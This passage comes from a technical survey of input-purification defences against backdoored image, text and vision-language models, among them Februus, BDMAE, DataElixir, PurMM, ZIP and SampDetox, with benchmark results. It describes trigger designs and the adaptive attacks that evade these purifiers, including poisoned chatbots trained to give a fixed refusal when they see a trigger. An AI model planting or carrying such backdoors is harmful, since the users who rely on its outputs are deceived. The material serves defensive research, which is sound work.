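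These results depend on a trigger that works on any image. When Do and colleagues retested STRIP at a generous false positive rate of 10%, it still handled patches and ordinary blends well but missed more than 90% of input-aware and WaNet triggers. Blending changes the image, so an input-aware trigger no longer matches it. WaNet warps the image, and the unwarped picture laid on top probably hides the distortion. STRIP also did poorly against very strong noise blends. Do and colleagues suspect that laying an image made mostly of noise over a clean picture is like adding a little noise to it, so the model still recognises the clean picture.

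Gao and colleagues themselves also conclude that STRIP appears ineffective against triggers that work only on certain source classes. They trained a CIFAR-10 model whose trigger succeeded 98.20% of the time on seven source classes, but only 19.7% of the time on ships and 12.4% on trucks. The entropies of benign and triggered images still differed on average, but a defender with no triggered examples would not know where to set the threshold.

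### Locating a region and repainting it

STRIP flags an image but cannot repair it. Methods that search for the trigger can do both, and they keep the rest of the image. The three described here mask the suspicious part and fill it in with plausible content.

Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2019), in *Februus*, reason that a trigger has to dominate the model's decision, so a map of what drove the decision should reveal it. Februus works in three steps:

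1. It computes a heatmap with Grad-CAM, a standard technique for explaining image classifiers. Each feature map in the model's last convolutional layer gets a weight, equal to the average gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to that map. The heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero and the result scaled to run from 0 to 1.
2. It covers every part of the image above a threshold (0.7 for CIFAR-10) with a grey box.
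3. A second network fills in the box. The defender trains it on unlabelled clean images with random holes, against two further networks that try to tell real pictures from repaired ones. One examines the whole image and the other only the repaired part.

The defender sets the threshold once for each task, removing as much as possible while losing less than 2% accuracy on held-out images. Februus needs access to the model's internals to compute the gradients.

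In Doan and colleagues' own tests on CIFAR-10, with an 8 × 8 picture of a flower as the trigger, Februus cut attack success from 100% to 0.25% and lowered clean accuracy only from 90.79% to 90.18%. The model then labelled 90.08% of triggered images correctly. They also tested Februus on a face-recognition model with a backdoor that worked only for 50 of 170 people, and attack success fell from 97.95% to 15.24%. Februus can weaken this kind of backdoor because the heatmap does not depend on the trigger working on other images.

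But because Februus scales the heatmap so that its highest value is 1, some region normally exceeds the threshold, and Februus repaints part of the image whether or not a trigger is there. That part is likely to be the trigger if there is one, and otherwise whatever identifies the object. Doan and colleagues' own results give some evidence of this, since their GTSRB model labelled 96.64% of triggered signs correctly after repainting, but only 95.13% of benign ones.

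The gap was far larger when Sun and colleagues retested the method, replacing Grad-CAM with two newer variants that suit deeper networks. On VGGFace2, a face-recognition benchmark, the model still recognised about 89% of triggered faces after repainting, but clean accuracy fell from 95.5% to 65.5% with one variant and 63.1% with the other.

Do and colleagues found losses of the same order, with Februus lowering clean accuracy by 27 to 56 points on their CIFAR-10 models and by 21 to 43 points on GTSRB. They also attribute the losses to Februus removing regions that contain no trigger but matter for the class, and they note that the original paper did not discuss this problem. On CIFAR-10, Februus reduced the success rate of patch attacks to 12.63%, but the rate was still 92.67% for image blends and 98.70% for WaNet attacks.

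These losses far exceed the 2% that Doan and colleagues' tuning rule allows. Either the retests set the threshold differently or no threshold satisfied the rule on these networks. Either way, the original figures are a poor guide to how Februus will behave on a new model.

#### Searching with a masked autoencoder

BDMAE, Sun and colleagues' method, needs access only to the model's final labels. It uses a masked autoencoder, a network trained on a large photo collection to fill in missing parts of images. The network divides an image into a 14 × 14 grid of squares and can produce a recognisable image even when three-quarters of the squares are hidden.

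BDMAE repeatedly hides random sets of squares in the image, uses a network to restore them, and gives every square two scores. The image score is high where the restored image looks unlike the original, because a trigger is unrelated to its surroundings and the network is unlikely to redraw it. The label score is high for squares whose removal tends to change the model's answer. Large, complex triggers stand out more on the image score, and small ones on the label score.

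Both scores are noisy at first. To refine them, BDMAE repeatedly hides a connected group of about half of the most suspicious squares, since most triggers are continuous shapes. If the label changes, it raises the scores of the hidden squares and lowers those of the others; otherwise, it does the reverse. BDMAE then averages the two scores, restores the squares that score above each of several thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6, and merges the results into one image. It raises the thresholds whenever they would select more than a quarter of the image.

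This lowers clean accuracy only slightly on small images. Sun and colleagues report that with the larger of two autoencoders, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.3% to 92.7%, and recovery accuracy was 91.1%. The loss grows with the number of classes and the detail in the images. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 69.5% with the larger autoencoder and to 59.0% with the smaller one.

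Recovery accuracy on that subset was again higher for triggered images (73.9%) than for benign ones (67.9%). The label score is a likely reason, because when an image has no trigger, the squares whose removal changes the model's answer are the ones that show the object.

Sun and colleagues say they designed BDMAE for local triggers. For triggers that cover the whole image, they suggest transforming the image before applying BDMAE.

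#### Testing one segment at a time

TRIM, from Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, searches over meaningful regions instead of a grid. A general-purpose segmentation network divides the image into regions, and TRIM skips any that cover more than a quarter of the image, since these are probably the main object or the background. It repaints each remaining region separately, submits the result to the model, and flags the region if the label changes. It then repaints all the flagged regions at once in the original image.

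On CIFAR-10, average attack success across five attacks fell from 97.94% to 3.77%, and average clean accuracy fell from 91.89% to 85.83%. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, attack success fell from 78.45% to 5.06% and clean accuracy from 81.58% to 76.81%. One of the five attacks is a blended attack, but the comparison uses 3 × 3-pixel triggers, so the blended area was presumably small. TRIM would never examine a region that filled the image.

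In tests against four less conventional attacks, TRIM's false positive rate was between 2.92% and 6.19%, and clean accuracy fell by between 1.9 and 5.6 points. The two ranges are close because TRIM flags a region only when repainting it changes the label. If the original label was right, the new one is wrong, so a false alarm on a correctly classified image causes a misclassification unless repainting several regions together restores the right label. A test that did not use the label could flag a benign image and repaint an unimportant region without reducing accuracy.

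TRIM was least effective against input-aware triggers, which still succeeded 16.34% of the time. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy suggest that these patterns are harder to isolate by region and less likely to match anything in TRIM's cache. The cache stores features of regions that TRIM has already checked, so it can reuse its decisions on similar regions. After 1,000 images, only 10.23% of candidate regions on CIFAR-10 and 27.66% on the ImageNet subset still needed repainting, but reuse can also repeat a mistaken decision.

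They also note that TRIM can miss a trigger when an image carries two. If one is strong enough to maintain the predicted label by itself, removing the weaker one doesn't change the label, so TRIM leaves it in place. In their test with two triggers, attack success still fell to 3.45%.

For detailed photographs, TRIM repaints with a diffusion model, which takes 5.87 seconds per region on one GPU, compared with 0.02 seconds for a classical method that spreads colour in from the edges. In another of TRIM's measurements, all the repainting for an image with some 50 regions took about 7 seconds. That total is hard to reconcile with 5.87 seconds per region unless most regions skip the diffusion model.

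### Watching the label under repeated diffusion

Zhou, Lv and colleagues (2023) designed *DATAELIXIR* to clean training sets, though others now use it on test inputs. It uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time. The method adds noise to an image to obscure any trigger, has the diffusion model restore the image, and repeats the cycle several times. It saves images along the way and has the suspect model label each one.

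A benign image should keep its label throughout purification, while a poisoned one should move from the target class to its true class. DataElixir therefore counts how often the second most common label occurs and treats a high count as a sign of poisoning. It also flags an image if the saved copies share a label that differs from the one in the dataset.

It then looks for the target class, which should have an unusually large number of flagged images, and their restored copies should be classified into many other classes. Only flagged images with the target label can be replaced. The replacement is a saved copy that differs a good deal from the original, to make sure the trigger is gone. When the true label is still uncertain, Zhou and colleagues train a new model on the cleaned data to help determine it.

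### BDMAE and DataElixir on the same attacks

Yu and colleagues compared BDMAE and DataElixir with their own purifier, SemPurify, on five attacks. SemPurify restores every image with a text-to-image model. They applied DataElixir only to test images, without the retraining. PhysicalBA is a patch attack trained to survive changes such as resizing, and the semantic blend mixes in a faint cartoon instead of noise. The last two columns give clean accuracy, attack success rate and recovery accuracy, in that order. All figures are percentages, and the undefended averages cover the five attacked models.

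| Benchmark | Attack | Undefended clean accuracy | BDMAE | DataElixir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 88.41 | 87.00 / 0.66 / 86.17 | 84.40 / 0.96 / 71.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | PhysicalBA | 94.59 | 94.38 / 16.14 / 77.92 | 94.57 / 1.02 / 72.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise blend | 87.96 | 86.69 / 30.51 / 30.11 | 88.03 / 0.97 / 64.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | Semantic blend | 88.30 | 86.96 / 97.00 / 2.80 | 88.30 / 0.89 / 68.14 |
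| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 88.47 | 86.33 / 57.27 / 32.58 | 87.55 / 2.77 / 67.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | Average | 89.55 | 88.27 / 40.32 / 45.92 | 88.57 / 1.32 / 68.94 |
| GTSRB | BadNets | 98.31 | 97.50 / 0.30 / 97.72 | 94.38 / 2.49 / 41.73 |
| GTSRB | PhysicalBA | 97.88 | 96.95 / 0.34 / 97.03 | 94.31 / 1.18 / 39.14 |
| GTSRB | Noise blend | 98.17 | 97.67 / 17.67 / 54.98 | 94.26 / 2.28 / 31.24 |
| GTSRB | Semantic blend | 98.03 | 97.31 / 98.20 / 1.77 | 96.16 / 6.04 / 33.91 |
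| GTSRB | WaNet | 98.13 | 97.27 / 14.64 / 77.18 | 95.02 / 56.13 / 25.68 |
| GTSRB | Average | 98.10 | 97.34 / 26.23 / 65.74 | 94.83 / 13.62 / 34.34 |

On CIFAR-10, both methods keep clean accuracy within about a percentage point of the undefended average, as expected from selective purification, but they fail in different ways.

BDMAE works very well when the trigger is a plain patch but hardly at all when it is a faint cartoon spread over the picture. The cartoon is in every square, so no square stands out, and the autoencoder restores each hidden square from neighbours that also contain the cartoon. Yu and colleagues also measured how closely the purified images resembled the inputs, and BDMAE scored best in most settings. They note that this is partly because BDMAE leaves triggers in place, so resemblance to the input is a poor measure of a purifier.

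DataElixir stops nearly all the attacks on CIFAR-10 but recovers only 68.94% of the true labels, and on GTSRB only 34.34%. Four of the five GTSRB attacks succeeded at most about 6% of the time, so most of the signs no longer triggered the backdoor but were still classified as the wrong sign. Label recovery may be low partly because DataElixir chooses a copy that differs a good deal from the original. The comparison also omits the retraining step that Zhou and colleagues use to settle doubtful labels, which may lower recovery further and makes the comparison somewhat unfair to DataElixir.

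Its high clean accuracy also fits its design, since it can replace only images labelled with the suspected target class. If it fails to identify the target, it may replace almost nothing. That would explain its result against the noise blend on Imagenette, a ten-class set of larger photographs. Clean accuracy there was 86.22%, practically the same as the undefended 86.19%, and the attack succeeded 96.66% of the time.

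DataElixir is slow as well. It took 15.3 seconds per Imagenette photograph, compared with 0.2 seconds for BDMAE.

### Text and multimodal models

Text lends itself to selective purification because a defender can delete a suspicious word and leave the rest of the sentence intact. *ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2021) does this with a language model that has no connection to the suspect classifier. Many early text attacks insert a rare, meaningless word such as "cf" as the trigger, which makes the sentence less natural. ONION removes each word in turn and measures the change in perplexity, a number that is high when the language model finds a text surprising:

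fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

Here p₀ is the perplexity of the whole sentence and pᵢ its perplexity without word i. Removing "cf" from "the film was cf wonderful" lowers the perplexity sharply, so "cf" gets a high score. ONION deletes every word that scores above a threshold.

An attacker can avoid this by using grammar as the trigger instead of an odd word. *Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) rewrites sentences to fit an uncommon but correct pattern, such as opening with a subordinate clause. No single word is out of place, and the attack remained effective against ONION. Gao and colleagues had suggested a text version of STRIP that would replace random words and flag an input whose label never changed. It would not depend on odd words, but they did not test it.

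Yu and colleagues tested the image methods on CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text descriptions, using an attack whose trigger is an invisible change to the image. On photographs of pets, BDMAE lowered clean accuracy from 96.00% to 86.80%, and 49.33% of attacks still succeeded. DataElixir did far better on these photographs than it had on traffic signs: 6.26% of attacks succeeded, and the model labeled 91.44% of triggered pictures correctly.

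*PurMM* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) studies chatbots that answer questions about pictures. Such a chatbot converts an image into a grid of tokens, each representing a small patch, and its layers spread their attention over the tokens as the model writes. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-v1.5-7B and InternVL2.5-8B on data in which a tenth of the images had a black square at the centre and a fixed refusal as the answer. Attention in the early layers looked much the same with and without the square, but in the deeper layers it concentrated on the square.

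PurMM uses this pattern to choose which tokens to remove. In every layer, it averages the attention that each image token receives, sorts the tokens into clusters, and marks the cluster with the highest average. This marks too many tokens, so PurMM keeps the marks only on tokens it also marked in the deeper half of the network and on marked tokens directly next to them. It then sets the tokens that are still marked to zero and has the model answer again. The defender needs access to the model's internals but does no training.

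The table gives each figure first without PurMM, then with it. Clean performance is percentage accuracy for the two question-answering tasks and a caption-quality score for Flickr30k.

| Model | Task | Clean performance | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | ScienceQA | 87.26 → 84.63 | 99.55 → 0.84 |
| LLaVA | IconQA | 82.30 → 80.07 | 84.40 → 4.04 |
| LLaVA | Flickr30k | 71.23 → 66.22 | 83.00 → 5.40 |
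| InternVL | ScienceQA | 97.92 → 90.33 | 97.47 → 8.53 |
| InternVL | IconQA | 97.21 → 93.94 | 93.07 → 31.52 |
| InternVL | Flickr30k | 47.84 → 46.19 | 85.50 → 27.30 |

With PurMM, LLaVA answered 83.94% of the triggered ScienceQA questions correctly, almost the same share as for benign questions. When Jiang and colleagues left out the check against the deeper layers, accuracy fell to 75.81%, and the caption score on triggered Flickr30k images dropped from 65.37 to 47.53.

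PurMM purifies only selected regions of an image, but it removes tokens from every image, including benign ones, because some cluster always has the highest average. Februus likewise always repaints some region. Removing tokens from benign images probably accounts for most of PurMM's loss in clean performance, which reaches 7.6 points for InternVL on ScienceQA.

Jiang and colleagues tried to defeat PurMM by dividing the model's attention among several triggers, but attack success on LLaVA was only 3.57% with three triggers at random positions. A logo that blended in with the picture was somewhat harder to remove, with attack success of 5.80%, and it lowered clean accuracy to 78.08%. All these triggers were local. Jiang and colleagues did not test a warp or a blend across the whole image, which would give the model's attention no single place to concentrate.

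## Replacing task data with a general-purpose image model

A learned filter that alters every input has no detection test for a trigger to evade. But it needs clean images from the model's task, which a customer of a hosted model may not have. Several recent methods also alter every input, but replace the task-specific filter with a large image model that someone else trained on ordinary pictures.

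*Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2023) explains why this might work. Most of a triggered image is ordinary content, such as a face or a car, and a large image generator has learned from many similar pictures. The trigger is a small patch or some coloured noise, which the training pictures are unlikely to contain. If the defender damages the image enough to break the trigger, the generator should then restore the ordinary content without restoring the trigger.

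The argument for the clean-data autoencoder was much the same, but it had a gap. Do and colleagues' filter with skip connections copied triggers it had never seen, because nothing forced it to remove them. With a general-purpose image model, damaging the input has to remove the trigger. Too little damage leaves the trigger intact, and too much destroys content that the generator can then only approximate.

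### Shrinking and padding

ShrinkPad, the simplest method of this kind, damages the image without repairing it. It shrinks the picture by a few pixels, then pads it back to full size, placing the picture at a random position within the frame. An example in *BackdoorBox* (2023), a software toolbox for backdoor research, shrinks a 32 × 32 image to 28 × 28 pixels, so the picture fills 77% of the frame.

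ShrinkPad comes from *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020). It works because many backdoors respond only to a trigger of a fixed size in a fixed place. An attacker can prepare for it by randomly shrinking the poisoned training images. In the 2020 experiments, attacks trained with up to 4 pixels of shrinkage still succeeded at very high rates when ShrinkPad shrank images by 4 pixels or fewer, and success dropped sharply only when it shrank them further. The defender therefore has to shrink images more than the attacker planned for, without knowing what amount the attacker chose.

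ShrinkPad also lowers accuracy sharply, though apparently not because it destroys much information. In CIFAR-10 tests by Yu and colleagues, clean accuracy fell from about 88% to between 58% and 60% on four of the five backdoored models. The fifth, with the PhysicalBA backdoor, had been trained on images that included physical transformations. Its clean accuracy fell only from 94.59% to 91.45%, but the attack still succeeded 91.14% of the time. That training seems to have made the network robust to shrinking of both the image and the trigger.

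### Adding noise and removing it

Diffusion purification adds a repair step. A diffusion model can clean up a picture that is only partly noise:

1. Mix the image x₀ with random noise z to get xₜ = √ᾱₜ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) z. The number ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t rises, typically over 1,000 steps.
2. Have the network estimate the noise in xₜ. Call the estimate ẑ. Solving the equation above for x₀ gives a rough guess at the image, (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) ẑ) / √ᾱₜ.
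3. Move a small step towards that guess, add a little fresh noise, and repeat from step 2 with t reduced by one, until t reaches 0.

The defender's main decision is how large a t to start from. Yang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *SampDetox*, calculate how easily one could tell a triggered image from its benign original once both are noisy. The KL divergence between the two noisy versions is

½ · ᾱₜ/(1 − ᾱₜ) · ‖x_benign − x_triggered‖²

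The divergence between the noised clean and triggered images always shrinks as noise increases. Suppose one trigger changes nine grey pixels by 0.5 each, a total squared difference of 2.25, and another shifts all 1,024 pixels of a small image by 0.02, a total of 0.41. At ᾱₜ = 0.9 the divergences are 10.1 and 1.8. With more noise, at ᾱₜ = 0.5, they fall to 1.1 and 0.2. The second trigger has the smaller divergence at both levels, so it takes less noise to hide.

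But the formula depends only on the size of a difference, so it applies equally to any two images. If two traffic signs differ only in a small marking, noise hides that marking as fast as it hides a trigger of the same size. The diffusion model can then restore only what it can infer from the rest of the image.

Yang and colleagues measured both effects on CIFAR-10 by varying t. The figures below are average percentages for attacks with nearly invisible triggers.

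| Noise steps | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Recovery accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.07 | 27.58 | 62.48 |
| 10 | 91.22 | 12.96 | 78.69 |
| 15 | 90.92 | 5.39 | 86.35 |
| 20 | 90.65 | 1.73 | 86.43 |
| 30 | 86.77 | 1.71 | 84.56 |
| 40 | 82.30 | 1.72 | 83.01 |

Adding noise up to 20 steps removes triggers with little loss of accuracy. Beyond 20 steps, the triggers are already gone, so more noise only lowers accuracy. A defender who has never seen the attack cannot make this table, and so cannot check whether 20 steps will also work against the next trigger.

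Purification with a general-purpose image model often fails to remove more visible triggers. Shi and colleagues tested DiffPure, a diffusion purifier designed for adversarial perturbations, on Imagenette photographs with a 9 × 9 patch. Clean accuracy fell from 84.99% to 78.85%, and the attack still succeeded 91.41% of the time.

### Guiding the repair with a blurred copy

ZIP, the method that Shi and colleagues propose, blurs the image and has a diffusion model redraw it from pure noise, using the blurred copy as a guide. They split an image x into two parts:

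x = A†Ax + (I − A†A)x

A is a blur that replaces each block of pixels with its average, A† enlarges the result to full size, and I leaves the image unchanged. So A†Ax is what survives the blur and the remainder is the detail it removes. The four grey pixels used earlier to illustrate patches show what happens when the blur averages neighbouring pairs:

| | Benign image | Image with patch |
|---|---|---|
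| Pixels | 0.20, 0.50, 0.80, 0.40 | 0.20, 0.50, 1.00, 0.00 |
| Pair averages, which survive | 0.35, 0.60 | 0.35, 0.50 |
| Detail, which the blur removes | −0.15, +0.15, +0.20, −0.20 | −0.15, +0.15, +0.50, −0.50 |

At each step, ZIP moves the image towards the surviving averages, and the diffusion model fills in the detail. This removes the patch's contrast, but the average is still 0.50 instead of 0.60. Shi and colleagues show more generally that the output is the ideal image plus a blurred copy of the trigger and a small error. Blurring would leave a smooth trigger almost unchanged.

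The guidance therefore weakens as denoising proceeds. At step t, the unguided diffusion result gets weight ᾱₜ^λ and the guided result gets 1 − ᾱₜ^λ. When ᾱₜ is 0.9, the unguided share is 81% with λ = 2 but only 35% with λ = 10.

The guide helps preserve clean accuracy. On the Imagenette model with the patch backdoor, clean accuracy was 75.13% after blurring followed by DiffPure, compared with 84.05% after ZIP. However, following the guide too closely can preserve the trigger. DDNM, an image-restoration method that also keeps the blurred content fixed, had slightly higher clean accuracy than ZIP, but the noise-blend attack still succeeded 93.37% of the time, compared with 8.35% after ZIP.

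ZIP's published results depend on settings that a defender could not have chosen in advance. Shi and colleagues used λ = 2 against the blend and λ = 10 against patches. Their main Imagenette results also match those for a blur over 2 × 2 blocks on the ordinary patch and 4 × 4 blocks on the other attacks. With 2 × 2 blocks, the noise blend still succeeds 26.11% of the time. But 4 × 4 blocks work almost as well as 2 × 2 blocks on the ordinary patch, with clean accuracy of 82.77% and attack success of 7.15%, so the choice of blur matters less than that figure suggests. Blurring over 8 × 8 blocks lowers clean accuracy too far, to between 71% and 77%.

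ZIP was also tested against an attacker who knows the purifier. This attacker stamps triggers on training images, runs them through ZIP and uses the output as the poisoned data. With no defence, the original trigger succeeds against the resulting model only 24.00% of the time. With the same version of ZIP in place, success rises to 79.89% because the purifier is now part of the trigger, and clean accuracy drops from 82.36% to 58.01%. When the defender switched to a different transformation, success fell to 18.47%, so the defence depends on the attacker not knowing which transformation the defender uses.

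### Strong noise only in places

Yang and colleagues avoid choosing one noise level for the entire image. They added noise to triggered images from ten attacks, 200 images for each, until the backdoor stopped working. Triggers that survived a lot of noise were also the easiest to see. SampDetox uses this pattern in two stages:

1. It adds 20 steps of noise to the whole image and restores it with a diffusion model, which should remove faint triggers.
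2. It compares the restored image with the input, region by region, using a structural similarity score. A visible trigger should come out more altered than its surroundings, because the diffusion model has not learned to draw it. SampDetox adds much more noise to the most altered regions, up to 120 steps, and restores the image again.

Visible triggers need the second stage. An attack that blends a picture of an apple into the image still succeeded 46.86% of the time after the first stage, but only 1.86% after both, while the share of true labels recovered rose from 35.51% to 89.95%. Wavy stripes across the whole image were harder to remove. Attack success fell from 92.33% to 11.03%, but the model recovered only 65.06% of the true labels because the strong noise had to cover much of the picture.

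The second stage reduces accuracy on benign images only slightly. When Yang and colleagues varied its strength from 40 to 250 steps, average clean accuracy stayed close to 92%. Recovery accuracy peaked at 85.22% with 120 steps and fell to 77.03% with 250. These averages differ slightly from the main results, so the trend is more informative than the exact figures.

SampDetox also resisted attackers who trained the backdoor on noisy triggers. A patch trained this way succeeded 82.12% of the time without a defence and 2.33% with SampDetox. This test was weaker than the one ZIP failed, because these attackers did not train on the purifier's own output.

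Triggers made of natural images are harder to remove. In one attack, the trigger is a combination of two ordinary pictures, which a diffusion model can redraw as easily as any other image. SampDetox reduced this attack's success rate from 90.17% to only 37.28%, and recovery accuracy was 38.45%. The approach assumes that triggers look unnatural, but an attacker can use ones that don't.

### Returning to cheap transformations

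Diffusion models are slow because they run the network many times for each image. *Lite-BD* (February 2026) is designed to be faster. In a preliminary test of ten transformations, each paired with a rough inverse, shrinking an image and enlarging it again reduced attack success the most. Lite-BD therefore shrinks each image by a random factor and enlarges it with a super-resolution network, which adds detail as it enlarges. The network is ready-made and was not trained on any of the task's data.

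Lite-BD then uses the model to label the redrawn image. If the label has changed, it returns that image. If not, it removes one band of spatial frequencies at a time and checks the label after each removal. If any removals change the label, it keeps the version with the highest of those bands removed and sharpens it. If none do, it returns the original image.

Lite-BD thus leaves some inputs unaltered, but this doesn't affect the predicted labels in the super-resolution stage, because it returns the original only when the redrawn image has the same label. The frequency stage can lower accuracy on benign images, because each band gives an image another chance to change its label, and any change to a correctly classified image is a mistake. However, this stage also catches triggers that super-resolution misses. The striped trigger succeeded 95.3% of the time after super-resolution alone and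 22.6% after both stages. For a smooth trigger spread over the image, the figures were 94.4% and 11.1%.

Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the better of two versions had a clean accuracy of 88.2%, compared with 93.3% for the undefended models. Attack success was 7.2% and recovery accuracy was 82.1%. ZIP had nearly the same clean accuracy, 87.9%, but recovered only 51.2% of the true labels, partly because a 6 × 6 patch succeeded against it every time. The same patch succeeded against SampDetox 98.8% of the time. *Lite-BD* suggests that the diffusion models redraw a patch of that size.

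The same version did worse on other benchmarks. Clean accuracy fell from 93.3% to 82.6% on GTSRB, and from 93.7% to 73.4% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. ZIP and SampDetox did better on these two, but *Lite-BD* notes that their diffusion models had trained on the benchmarks themselves, data this approach is meant to do without.

### Guiding the repair with embeddings and tags

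SemPurify, which Yu and colleagues published in October 2026, also blurs each image and redraws it, but gives the generator a description of the content as well:

1. The Recognize Anything Model, a general-purpose image tagger, turns the input into an embedding (a long list of numbers that records visual features) and a set of tags such as "church", "tower" and "sky".
2. SemPurify blurs the input.
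3. A version of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, redraws the picture. The blurred copy supplies the layout, the tags act as a text prompt, and the embedding supplies finer detail.

The tagger processes the image before it is blurred, so its input includes any trigger. Yu and colleagues rely on the trigger having no meaning for an unpoisoned tagger. In their example, a patch makes the backdoored classifier label a church as a dog. The patch also adds "daylight" and "lead to" to the tagger's output, but not "dog".

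Yu and colleagues tested the embedding and the tags separately on Imagenette. Against the ordinary patch, clean accuracy was 68.84% with tags alone, 83.21% with the embedding alone and 83.18% with both. Attack success was 0.16%, 1.07% and 0.99% respectively. The embedding therefore accounts for nearly all the preserved detail, but it also seems to let slightly more of the trigger through. Tags help mainly against the blended cartoon, where adding them to the embedding raised clean accuracy from 73.42% to 79.36%. Against WaNet, adding them lowered it from 82.39% to 76.94%. Differences of a few points may not mean much, however, because SemPurify's recovery accuracy against WaNet is 76.91% in this test and 82.34% in the main comparison. They do not explain the gap.

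SemPurify's restoration network is an existing checkpoint that the defender does not retrain. But the defender has to trust both the generator and the tagger, and a supplier who could poison a classifier could also poison either one.

### Accuracy and speed compared

Yu and colleagues ran SemPurify against ShrinkPad, ZIP and SampDetox on the five attacks they also used for BDMAE and DataElixir. They did not include Lite-BD. Each cell gives average clean accuracy, attack success rate and recovery accuracy, in per cent. The averages for undefended clean accuracy include one model without a backdoor. The last column gives seconds per 256 × 256 photograph.

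| Method | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Imagenette | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89.36 / 99.89 / 10.08 | 98.08 / 99.77 / 5.90 | 86.15 / 89.92 / 18.82 | – |
| ShrinkPad | 65.30 / 21.86 / 43.48 | 51.44 / 8.45 / 44.69 | 77.78 / 20.29 / 58.53 | 0.005 |
| ZIP | 75.66 / 2.73 / 71.71 | 81.30 / 6.77 / 75.29 | 81.25 / 6.61 / 78.79 | 1.04 |
| SampDetox | 78.13 / 0.90 / 74.45 | 51.94 / 5.27 / 46.98 | 85.65 / 29.44 / 59.05 | 12.21 |
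| SemPurify | 86.29 / 1.19 / 85.00 | 90.81 / 2.35 / 85.76 | 83.71 / 3.18 / 82.57 | 0.51 |

SemPurify has the highest recovery accuracy on all three benchmarks, and purified inputs get the right label about as often whether or not they carried a trigger. However, the model misclassifies more benign images with SemPurify than with no defense, by about 3 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 7 on GTSRB and 2 on Imagenette. SemPurify also needs the most memory, 5.8 gigabytes compared with 1.6 for ZIP.

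SemPurify's advantage was smaller on CLIP, which matches images to text. On photographs of pets, it lowered clean accuracy from 96.00% to 93.40% and recovered 93.30% of the true labels, compared with 92.11% for SampDetox and 90.40% for ZIP.

The older methods did much better in their developers' own tests than in these. On GTSRB models with the standard patch backdoor, SampDetox had a clean accuracy of 94.56% in the original tests by Yang and colleagues, 89.2% in those of *Lite-BD* and 54.83% here. ShrinkPad has almost no settings to choose, yet its clean accuracy was 78.33% in the tests by Shi and colleagues, 41.84% here and 9.1% in those of *Lite-BD*. A ranking from any one of these papers may therefore not hold for another classifier or other settings.

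Speed varies as much. Yang and colleagues report that SampDetox takes 0.5 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, or 0.07 with a faster sampling method that skips most of the denoising steps and barely changes accuracy. *Lite-BD* reports 6.17 seconds for SampDetox on the same benchmark and 0.05 for its own method. When many inputs arrive at once, ZIP can tile 64 small images into one large one and purify them together. Shi and colleagues found that this cut the time per image from 2.3 seconds to 0.07.

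### Why the losses differ between datasets

Resolution explains part of the pattern. A 256 × 256 photograph has 64 times as many pixels as a 32 × 32 one. Averaging 64 independent noise values divides their spread by 8, so a given amount of noise per pixel hides much less of a large photograph. Blurring also hides less of a large photograph. Averaging over 4 × 4 blocks reduces a CIFAR-10 image to an 8 × 8 grid of values, but an Imagenette photograph to 64 × 64, which is still easy to recognise.

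In tests by Yu and colleagues, SampDetox lowered Imagenette accuracy by only half a percentage point, but the noise-blend attack still succeeded 97.71% of the time. If the tests used the noise levels that Yang and colleagues recommend based on small images, the noise was probably too weak to disturb either the photographs or the trigger.

SampDetox and ShrinkPad each lowered clean accuracy on GTSRB by about 46 points. Resolution cannot explain this loss, because GTSRB images are as small as those of CIFAR-10. Traffic signs often differ only in a digit or a small symbol, so a generator that redraws a blurred 3 as an 8 produces a natural-looking sign with the wrong meaning. Yang and colleagues tested a similar problem with photographs of textures, which a classifier must tell apart by fine detail. Clean accuracy fell from 65.42% to 57.46% with SampDetox, 43.17% with ZIP and 41.27% with ShrinkPad.

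ZIP's effect on clean accuracy also depends on the classifier. On Shi and colleagues' GTSRB models, blurring alone lowered clean accuracy by only 3 points, so ZIP had little damage to repair and lost less than one point. On their CIFAR-10 models, blurring alone lowered it by 31 points, and ZIP still lost 5. In Yu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, clean accuracy with ZIP was 82.55% for the model with the patch backdoor but 58.77% for the one with the WaNet backdoor. The blur may be triggering the WaNet backdoor on benign images, as with Do and colleagues' plain autoencoder.

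A general-purpose generator must also have been trained on the kind of picture it repairs. SampDetox's main results come from a separate diffusion model for each benchmark. When Yang and colleagues instead used one trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changed, probably because CIFAR-10 also consists of everyday animals and vehicles. Recovery accuracy for the standard patch fell from 90.15% to 85.02%, because the generator has to fill in more of the image when it repairs a visible trigger.

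Faces were a different matter. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier with a patch backdoor to recognise 100 people, and tried SampDetox with four diffusion models:

| Diffusion model's training data | Clean accuracy (%) | Recovery accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No purification | 94.38 | 1.27 |
| The same set of faces | 92.06 | 91.65 |
| Other faces from the same collection | 90.27 | 89.73 |
| ImageNet | 55.47 | 52.06 |
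| ImageNet, then fine-tuning on faces | 88.56 | 89.27 |

Attack success was below 2% with all four, so a defender who checked only whether the trigger still worked would have missed the drop in accuracy. The ImageNet model presumably redrew plausible faces that no longer looked like the right people. For DataElixir, Zhou and colleagues explicitly assume a diffusion model trained on images that are the same kind as the task's, or similar. Fine-tuning on faces recovered most of the lost accuracy, but it requires the defender to have clean face images.

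## Changing the model's labels, features or weights

A filter in front of an unchanged model has to alter an image enough to break any trigger, but not so much that the model no longer gives the image its original label. Several groups have tried to ease this conflict by also changing the meaning of the model's output labels, the features it computes, or its weights.

### Shuffling the output labels

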